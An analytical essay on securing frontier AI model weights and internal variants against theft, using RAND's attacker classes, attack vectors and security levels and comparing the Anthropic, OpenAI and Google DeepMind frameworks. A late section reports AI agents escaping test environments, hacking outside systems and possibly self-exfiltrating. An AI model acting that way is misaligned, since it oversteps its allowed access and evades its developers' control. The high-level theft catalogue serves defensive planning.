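A common mistake is to protect the model that the public knows about and forget a more dangerous version of it. Suppose a developer argues that its assistant is safe because it has good filters and secure weights. The evidence for security covers who can log in to the servers that answer customers and how much data can leave them. On a research cluster, the company also keeps a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and another that researchers trained on biology data to find out how dangerous the model could become. More people can copy these files, and nobody reviews the access logs. Everything in the safety case may be true, but a thief who reaches the research cluster can steal a more dangerous model than the one the safety case describes.

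The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier companies do not match their security to the risk of the models they use internally. It recommends an inventory that includes models without safeguards, models built for internal work such as monitoring, models with extra or less restricted abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, and model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Some of these models may never go through a full evaluation because the company doesn't plan to release them. The essay doesn't cite a theft of such a model, and outsiders can't see how companies guard them, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

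Two OpenAI models show why a list should record how a variant differs from its parent. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 Cyber, a model for vetted defenders, to have additional hacking abilities and fewer restrictions. GPT-5.5 Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. Stealing GPT-5.5 Cyber would therefore do little more than save time for a thief who already had GPT-5.5. A thief who had GPT-5.4 would gain new abilities from GPT-5.4 Cyber, so that variant needs a separate assessment and perhaps stronger protection than its parent.

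Anthropic gives a model derived from another the same protection tier as its parent, so a variant with reduced refusals can't drop to a lower tier just because it is internal. This policy works less well when further training adds an ability. In February 2026, the most capable base for Anthropic's "other finetuned models" was Haiku 4.5, an ASL-2 model, and Anthropic described the resulting models as "presumably similar" to their base in capabilities. Anthropic filters fine-tuning data for harmful content, with a few exceptions, so the presumption is reasonable for most of these models. But a safety case that depends on this presumption should test any variant whose training data could teach the dangerous ability.

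According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI's safety framework requires additional safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company releases it. The essay objects that an internal model could be riskier than the best public one without reaching that level, or could reach it without anyone running the tests. It proposes automatically checking the risks of every internal model, including what a malicious person could do with a stolen copy. For most variants this need not take long, because the developer mainly has to know that the variant exists, what its training added or removed, and where the copies are.

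### Know-how that helps a rival rebuild the model

Valuable secrets also include what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, which are new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems substantially better or cheaper. Examples are ways to train a model, improve it after training and run it efficiently. The term excludes weights, raw data and knowledge that is already public.

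A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen insight may let them build better models for years. The report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who learned of it before publication would not have had a working model, but with computing power, data and skilled engineers, they could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

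Under the inclusion rule, whether a secret training recipe belongs on the list therefore depends on the attacker. A novice who has the recipe still can't use the dangerous ability, so the recipe stays off the list if novices are the only concern. A state or a rival company with its own data centres might be able to rebuild the model from it, and the cost of doing so is falling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The report also warns that techniques for fine-tuning or prompting could let small teams get more out of public models. If a developer finds a way to make an open-weight model dangerous for a few thousand dollars, that recipe needs protection even against attackers with modest resources.

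Developers cannot guard insights the way they guard files. RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and off laptops, but researchers need ideas in their notes, code and conversations. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Participants in the RAND workshop said an insight as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

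Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code to recruiting employees. Most also apply to weights. The six added for insights are watching someone's screen over their shoulder, surveillance from inside the building, surveillance from outside it, coaxing insights out of staff, recruiting former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets. Experts judged several of the 44 feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords.

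The report sets out five insight security levels, each for a more capable class of attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds to the corresponding level of weight security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it |
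| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists, screening of new staff |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Encryption between compartments, strict travel policies |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No remote work on insights, on-site living quarters |

The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts and a literature review, so they are a reasonable starting point but not a tested standard. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones were worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights to protect, and accept that a company might aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights.

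A safety case can do the same if it separates the claim that nobody will steal the model from the claim that nobody will rebuild it, since the first does not establish the second. In a case about novices, the developer can usually leave out know-how and explain that novices couldn't afford to use it. It is harder to justify leaving it out of a case that has to hold against a state with its own data centres.

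## Deciding which attackers the argument must exclude

How much security the files on the list need depends on who might try to steal them. A safety case can claim only that certain attackers are unlikely to succeed, because no developer can honestly rule out theft by everyone. It should therefore name those attackers and explain why the remaining ones don't threaten its conclusion. RAND's 2024 study provides terms for describing them. It classifies attackers, lists the ways to steal weights and defines matching levels of security, based on interviews with 32 people, including security staff at AI companies, national security officials and specialists in insider threats.

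### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity, meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
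| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

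OC3 also includes insiders, who have much less money and skill than a syndicate but start with access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same group can fall into different classes. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it uses the same attack against thousands of companies. An intelligence agency may run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. To judge whether a safety case covers a particular country, a reviewer therefore has to consider how high a priority that country places on obtaining the model.

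### The 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws the target has not patched; known flaws with no complete patch; individual zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not know about); a large stock of zero-days |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed passwords; expanding limited access |
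| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; bugs in the access-control code; secrets that undermine a protocol |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that cause code to run; extracting the model through queries; distillation |
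| Difficult access to data or networks (3) | Reaching networks that have no internet connection; signals that leak from hardware; wiretaps |
| Physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive machines; planted devices; access to devices elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating hardware protections; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information |
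| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation approved |

Most of these attack vectors have been used somewhere. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Good protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

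### How firm the feasibility estimates are

For each vector, RAND estimated how likely one operation from each class would be to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores in RAND's assessment:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
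| Finding and using an individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Extracting the model through queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with ordinary protections, unless the vector was about defeating a particular defence. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. The scores also describe the most capable attacker in each class. So a 5 does not mean an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model. But each score covers only one operation, and the chance that somebody succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

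The experts first gave their own scores, then commented on RAND's drafts and discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. Some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so RAND settled on a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It rejected claims that the evidence contradicted, such as the claim that a class of attackers could not carry out an attack its members had already carried out.

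The experts agreed fairly well on ordinary hacking and on attackers up to OC3, but much less on OC4 and OC5, and on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. For the AI-specific vectors, they mostly agreed that nobody knew. These disagreements matter most in a safety case that has to exclude states. According to the scores, nine vectors are infeasible for OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text counts eight), and nearly all of them are in categories where the experts disagreed or were unsure.

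RAND thought the estimates were more likely to be too low than too high. Sophisticated intruders often stay hidden for years, and many of its national security experts said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores are also from 2024, when RAND gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of finding and using a zero-day. Given Mythos 5's results on Firefox, an amateur with an unrestricted model of that kind may belong in a higher class than one based on a $1,000 budget.

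### The five security levels

Each security level is for the attacker class of the same number, and it includes the measures of all lower levels.

| Level | What the system should do | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
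| SL3 | Likely thwart criminal syndicates or insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

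RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest security level, than for SL4. It wrote that an SL4 system "can likely" stop most OC4 operations, but only that someone could plausibly claim the same for SL5 against OC5. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later proposed a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, with one-way data links, limited connectivity and fixed software.

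Even at the lower levels, an attacker that the measures are meant to "thwart" may still have some chance of success. RAND generally assigned a measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack vector that the measure addresses. It gave OC3 attackers a score of 1 for placing a candidate in a job, which still allows up to a 20% chance of success against an ordinary company. The other measures at SL3 should make this harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

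The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, and argued over details at SL3. Above SL3, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND said its lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A safety case can use a level to state its goal, but it needs other evidence that the developer has reached it.

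### Matching the attackers to the harm

RAND deliberately did not say which level a given model needs. A safety case can work this out in five steps:

1. Name the harm that the case claims will not happen.
2. List who would cause it if they had the weights.
3. List who could steal the weights, whatever their reasons.
4. For each thief who would not cause the harm, list who might receive the weights from them through a sale, a leak or a second theft.
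5. Keep every thief who would cause the harm or whose copy could reach someone who would. The strongest of them sets the level.

Skipping from the second step to the last, and choosing a level that stops the people who would do the harm, works only if those people have to steal the weights themselves. After the LLaMA leak, people could get the weights without stealing them.

Suppose the claim is that a model will not help a small group make a known biological weapon. This is close to the threat in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which describes individuals or small groups with limited resources. Most such groups would themselves be OC1 or OC2 attackers, but SL2 is not enough, because someone more capable could steal the weights and pass them on. A criminal syndicate could sell them to anyone who paid, and an angry employee could publish them for free. Both are in OC3, so the argument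 needs at least SL3. States can also steal the weights, and the argument needs SL4 or SL5 if a copy could get from a state to the small group.

The procedure is simpler for a claim that no state will use the model to attack another country's power grid, because the same state would steal and misuse the model. The remaining question is how much effort the state would put into the theft. The operation is OC4 if the state treats the model as one useful target among many, but it could be OC5 if the state expects a decisive military advantage. Because a developer has no reliable way to know a foreign government's priorities, it is safer to assume OC5, which requires SL5.

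Since RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, a claim about state cyberattacks probably can't rest on weight security alone. The developer could argue instead that the model adds little to what a capable state can already do with its own hackers and models. That argument would still hold if the weights were stolen, but it gets harder to make as models get better at hacking.

Weaker attackers still matter in the second example, because a syndicate or an employee could sell the weights to a state. Defences that stop an OC5 operation should stop the syndicate too. The employee needs separate attention, because a developer can spend heavily on keeping outsiders out and still give too many staff permission to copy files.

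### State theft when the feared misuser is a lone actor

One reason to leave states out of the biological case is that a government that can steal frontier weights probably has scientists who could make a known weapon without them, and it has little reason to arm a lone terrorist. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving targeted state attacks out of its ASL-3 security standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) quotes the passage of Anthropic's policy, according to which further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm.

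All of this may be true, but it is about what the state would do with the weights, and the safety case is about what a lone actor could do. A state's theft still matters if a lone actor ends up with a copy. Excluding states therefore also requires assuming that the state would keep the weights to itself for as long as they would make a lone actor more dangerous, which may be years.

There are decent reasons to expect a state that steals a model to try to keep the weights from spreading. The model is worth more to the state if its rivals do not have it, and publishing the weights would reveal the theft. If a terrorist used the model to start an epidemic, it could also reach the state's own population.

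However, an organisation that tries to keep its tools secret can still fail. RAND includes several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and the press reports it cites describe the loss of hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA. Although the NSA wanted to keep its tools secret, outsiders published some of them, and one soon became part of WannaCry, a ransomware attack that RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

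Hacking tools are much smaller than weights, so the comparison isn't exact. But a government that wants to benefit from a stolen model has to let people use it, and each new data centre or contractor gives someone another chance to copy it. This second thief may face much weaker security than the developer had. The government might also share the weights with domestic companies, and one of them might publish a model built from them.

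The premise is probably safest over a few months, and it gets weaker as more people in the state's programme gain access. But if open-weight models reach the same abilities in that time, an old stolen copy gives a lone actor little that they couldn't download. A case that leaves states off its list of attackers should estimate how long the state will keep the weights secret and compare that with how long the stolen model would remain unusually dangerous. If the developer can't defend the premise, it has to include the state among the attackers, even though the state would never use the weights to make a weapon.

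### Insiders and the ASL-3 dispute

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is an example of a developer publicly stating which attackers it plans to defend against. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that applied in 2025, Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop novel attacks with zero-days.

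Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered only some employees. On 14 May 2025, the month it introduced the standard, Anthropic excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. RAND's OC3 has no such exception and gives a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably not meeting this standard. He reasoned that weights are at most as secure as the data centres that hold them, and Anthropic ran Claude in many data centres belonging to Amazon and Google and would soon use Microsoft's too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its espionage team to take Claude's weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought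 a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had included corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would defend against, so on his reading it had promised to withstand such an attack.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic's written commitment didn't match what it was doing, but he did not call its decision to use these data centres especially reckless.

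Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the policy's exclusion for sophisticated insiders put the scenario outside its scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners. His main worry about models at this level was lone terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. Habryka objected that hardly anyone would read "insider" to include another company's staff. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader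 reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

Karnofsky later explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy said "systems that process model weights" instead. He considered a partner's employees in scope if they could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. Habryka still doubted this, but the disagreement had narrowed mostly to the factual question of whether someone with physical access to a cloud provider's machines can get the weights out.

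Another commenter argued that a well-run cloud prevents this. Amazon's Nitro System gives Amazon staff no way to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's paper on protecting models in use describes measures that most data centres lack. Nitro's design is evidence that a rogue technician would fail, but it is less reassuring if a company's leaders decide to steal the weights, because the company controls the building, the machines and the records of who entered.

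Habryka was right about the wording, because a reader could not tell from the policy whether the attackers Anthropic promised to stop included a data-centre manager at Amazon. Anthropic's own staff were unsure why it was worded that way. Karnofsky had a good point about the threat, since an executive who steals a rival's model to improve their own products is not going to make a biological weapon. But that defence, like the one about states, depends on the premise that the thief keeps the weights secure. It also wouldn't apply to a safety case about harm that a rival AI company could cause with the weights.

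Another commenter raised a further problem with excluding insiders. Outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company without strong protection against employees who can reach the weights may also have little protection against a criminal who has stolen one of their logins. ASL-3 is supposed to stop criminals. RAND likewise expects measures against insiders to help against outsiders who pose as them.

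A developer can avoid most of this dispute in its safety case by counting anyone with legitimate access to its own or a supplier's systems as an insider, and then describing what access insiders have. Some have no access to the machines that hold the weights. Others can touch or administer those machines but have no permission to read the weights, and a few have that permission. The developer should state roughly how many people are in each group and which of them it claims to stop. Anthropic has since replaced the policy, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, quotes Habryka calling the old one "obviously unworkable".

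### The model as an unauthorised actor

A model that works inside the developer's network could also copy its own or another model's weights without permission. RAND's 38 vectors do not include this. In February 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and other work inside the company. Its risk report from that month lists "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's control, as one of eight main pathways to serious harm from sabotage. Anthropic judged the overall risk from sabotage to be very low but not negligible.

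The possibility is less remote than it was when RAND wrote its list. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project outside the test. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said no harm resulted. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If an agent can break into outside systems, its developer can't assume that the developer's own systems are safe from the agent.

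RAND's attacker classes don't fit an AI model well, because a model has no budget and can't enter a building. It is closest to an insider with whatever permissions the developer has granted, but it may have a professional hacker's skill and work in many copies at once. A developer can assess it as an insider, using its permissions and its results in hacking tests. Those tests need to cover the newest internal model, which may be more capable than any model the public can use.

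A model can be a security risk even if it has no goals of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access might show secrets to staff who aren't allowed to see them. An attacker who poisons a model's training data could also exploit its access. In both cases a person benefits from the model's access, so the developer has to consider what that person could reach through the model as well as directly.

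In the matching procedure, the model counts as a possible thief whenever it can reach systems that store or process weights. If the claim is that no AI system will escape the developer's control, the model would also be the one causing the harm. For the biological claim, the risk depends on where the copy ends up. If a model moved weights to a rented server with an ordinary password, even an OC1 attacker might be able to take them from there.

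## Comparing the security levels that developers and regulators set

Once a developer has decided which attackers its safety case must exclude, it can check whether its published policy covers them. Most leading AI companies have a safety framework that sets out how they will protect the weights of a dangerous model, and several governments now require one. A framework supports a safety case only if the promised security would stop the attackers that the case excludes and is in place for as long as the weights exist.

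METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, compared 12 companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found measures for securing weights in 11 of them. The exception was the framework of Naver, a South Korean company, which does include restrictions on deployment. Any safety argument based on those restrictions also needs secure weights, so Naver would have to support that premise from outside its framework.

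Cohere and NVIDIA had weight security but no capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger protection. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had thresholds, weight security and deployment safeguards. All four had conditions for halting deployment, but only Meta and Microsoft also had conditions for halting development. This difference matters for theft because a company that cancels a release still has the weights on its servers.

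### Requirements at each threshold

The table compares the requirements of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Anthropic entry draws on version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, and the OpenAI entry on the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and the Google DeepMind entry relies on a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. RAND designed security level 2 (SL2) to defend against opportunistic professionals, SL3 against criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL4 against standard operations by leading states.

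| Developer and threshold | Security | RAND level named or closest | Same threshold as deployment safeguards? | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: model helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Closest to SL3, without some insiders | Yes | Already in place |
| Anthropic: model replaces the scarce experts needed for new weapons | At least ASL-3; SL4 recommended for the industry | SL4, as a recommendation | Yes | No date for SL4 |
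| Anthropic: possibly misaligned model in a high-stakes setting | No measure against weight theft | None | No | – |
| Anthropic: model automates AI research | Security research and full logging of AI development; SL4 recommended for the industry | SL4, as a recommendation | Yes | No date for SL4 |
| OpenAI: High, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity | "High" security controls | None named | Yes | During development |
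| OpenAI: High, in AI self-improvement | "High" security controls | None named | Security only | During development |
| OpenAI: Critical, in any of the three areas | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | None named | Yes | During development |
| Google DeepMind: misuse risks | Security Level 2+ | SL2, with additions | Yes | Some measures before the threshold |

Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the attackers RAND had in mind for SL3, although the label makes the standard sound only slightly stronger than SL2. A safety case could cite Security Level 2+ to show which attackers Google intends to stop. It would still need evidence that the measures are as strong as SL3, since RAND's level also calls for two independent layers of security.

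For models at the High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse only by the time of external deployment. This timing is sensible because outsiders can steal a model before OpenAI offers a service through which they could misuse it. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a threshold.

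### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations to the industry

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented future security standards as its own commitments. Its policy reserved an "ASL-4" security standard for more dangerous models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, equate this standard with RAND's SL4. The commitment was always conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

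Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept ASL-3 protections in the first category but moved SL4 to the second, so a safety case can no longer cite the policy as a promise to reach SL4. Anthropic's reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer, so a careful company that paused to improve its security could fall behind less careful ones.

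At the lower biological threshold, Anthropic's plan is stricter than its recommendation. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. It says the argument about theft will probably require precautions against opportunistic thieves, such as central control over software updates. ASL-3 fits the argument better than SL2 because it also covers criminal syndicates and most employees, who could pass the weights on. However, a company could read the recommended precautions as SL2.

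At the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends stricter security for developers in general than it plans for itself. It says a developer should be able to argue that even well-resourced groups could not cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights, and it expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible system of rules for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. That plan would not fully support a safety case that has to rule out attacks by leading state agencies.

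Anthropic will act on its recommendations more firmly in two situations, but both require a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it can.

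A model that could replace experts in biological weapons but could not automate AI research would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic would still make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if the cost were comparable, but would not necessarily delay anything. It also says that in other cases it would strongly consider a pause.

For models that automate AI research, the recommended security may be too weak to support the recommended argument. The developer should show that no user or team, including one backed by a top-tier state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through theft of the model. Anthropic again suggests roughly SL4. But a leading state would have strong reason to make such a model a top-priority target, and RAND's level for defending against such operations is SL5. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work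 on version 3.0, does not think SL5 is currently possible. That explains why Anthropic doesn't ask for SL5, but the argument about states still needs other support.

Anthropic adds that developers bound by the same safety rules would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Leaving a rival's espionage team off the list of attackers is reasonable if the rules also require the rival to protect any weights it steals from being stolen again.

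### Insiders and the number of people with access

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state from ASL-3 in May 2025, and explained why in the policy's changelog. Its biological threat model involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any request, was more likely than theft to lead to such access. It added that only a small number of employees might be able to steal the weights, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

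The second reason confuses the number of people who could steal the weights with the number who could then use them. One employee who publishes the weights gives everyone access. Anthropic may still be right that a leak is much less likely than a universal jailbreak, but showing this requires an estimate of how likely each employee is to leak the model, as well as a count of employees.

Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for models that automate AI research. Even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer also has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. A safety case that meets this recommendation would have to include the variants with reduced refusals in its list of files.

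### The revised threshold for new weapons

Anthropic changed the definition of its higher biological threshold in May 2026 but kept the sentence about SL4. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19.

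Under the definition in version 3.4, the model has to substitute for scarce human expertise. A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists must be able to design and deploy a new weapon with the model instead. The weapon only has to cause damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The new definition therefore sets a higher bar for the model's capability, although the weapon can be less destructive than before. Anthropic says the change better matches the threat it is concerned about.

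The following month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams. Significant help to such teams seems closer to the February definition than to the May one, but the February definition also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have met it. A safety case that cites a threshold should give the policy version, because changing the definition can move a model out of the group for which Anthropic recommends SL4, even if its weights are no less dangerous.

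### OpenAI's first Critical model

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI postponed deciding which safeguards and security controls a model at the Critical level would need. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified ones that met a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, this level includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

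OpenAI had to apply the rule in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. It began to add stricter controls, including isolated test environments, encryption and better protection of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

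The pause was only partial. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and evaluation met the strictest security requirements, while a significant number of jobs were still waiting. The company had also stopped some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

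In these announcements, OpenAI lists types of security control but does not name the attackers they should stop. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the security for a Critical model is closer to SL3 or SL4, or how much stronger it is than the High standard. OpenAI probably has good reasons to keep some technical details private, but Anthropic published a list of attackers for ASL-3 without revealing how it would stop them.

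OpenAI's public argument for releasing Astra also omits theft. It says the model could cause severe cyber harm in two ways, through malicious people using it or through its own unauthorised actions. A thief is a malicious user, but the safeguards against misuse are refusals, classifiers, monitoring and limits on who gets the advanced abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these safeguards would restrain someone who had the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints under internal deployment, but the argument for release also depends on them.

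Another weakness is that the August controls came after several days of evaluations, when Astra's weights already existed. Encryption added in August does not protect a checkpoint that someone copied in July. A developer can avoid this problem by setting the security for a training run according to the abilities it expects the model to have, with some margin.

### State laws in the United States

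California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. In the passage METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The developer chooses those thresholds but must then follow its own framework. This requirement makes a published security promise more valuable to a reviewer, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less.

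OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law. The framework lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and physical controls at data centres. OpenAI also screens staff, limits the rate of access to model parameters and restricts outgoing connections by default. Together, these measures look closest to RAND's SL3, but the document doesn't specify a RAND level.

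The same document sorts cyber and biological abilities into three tiers, and the third tier's descriptions closely match those of Critical models in the *Preparedness Framework*. The security measures are the same for every tier, so on paper, a model that gives little more help than a search engine gets the same security as one that finds unknown flaws in critical systems. OpenAI is stricter in practice, as its treatment of Astra showed, and OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A reviewer needs both documents, because the one written to comply with the law doesn't show which models get the stronger protection.

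According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. California requires developers to follow their frameworks, but this does not make Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 legally binding, because Anthropic has explicitly declined to commit to SL4 unilaterally.

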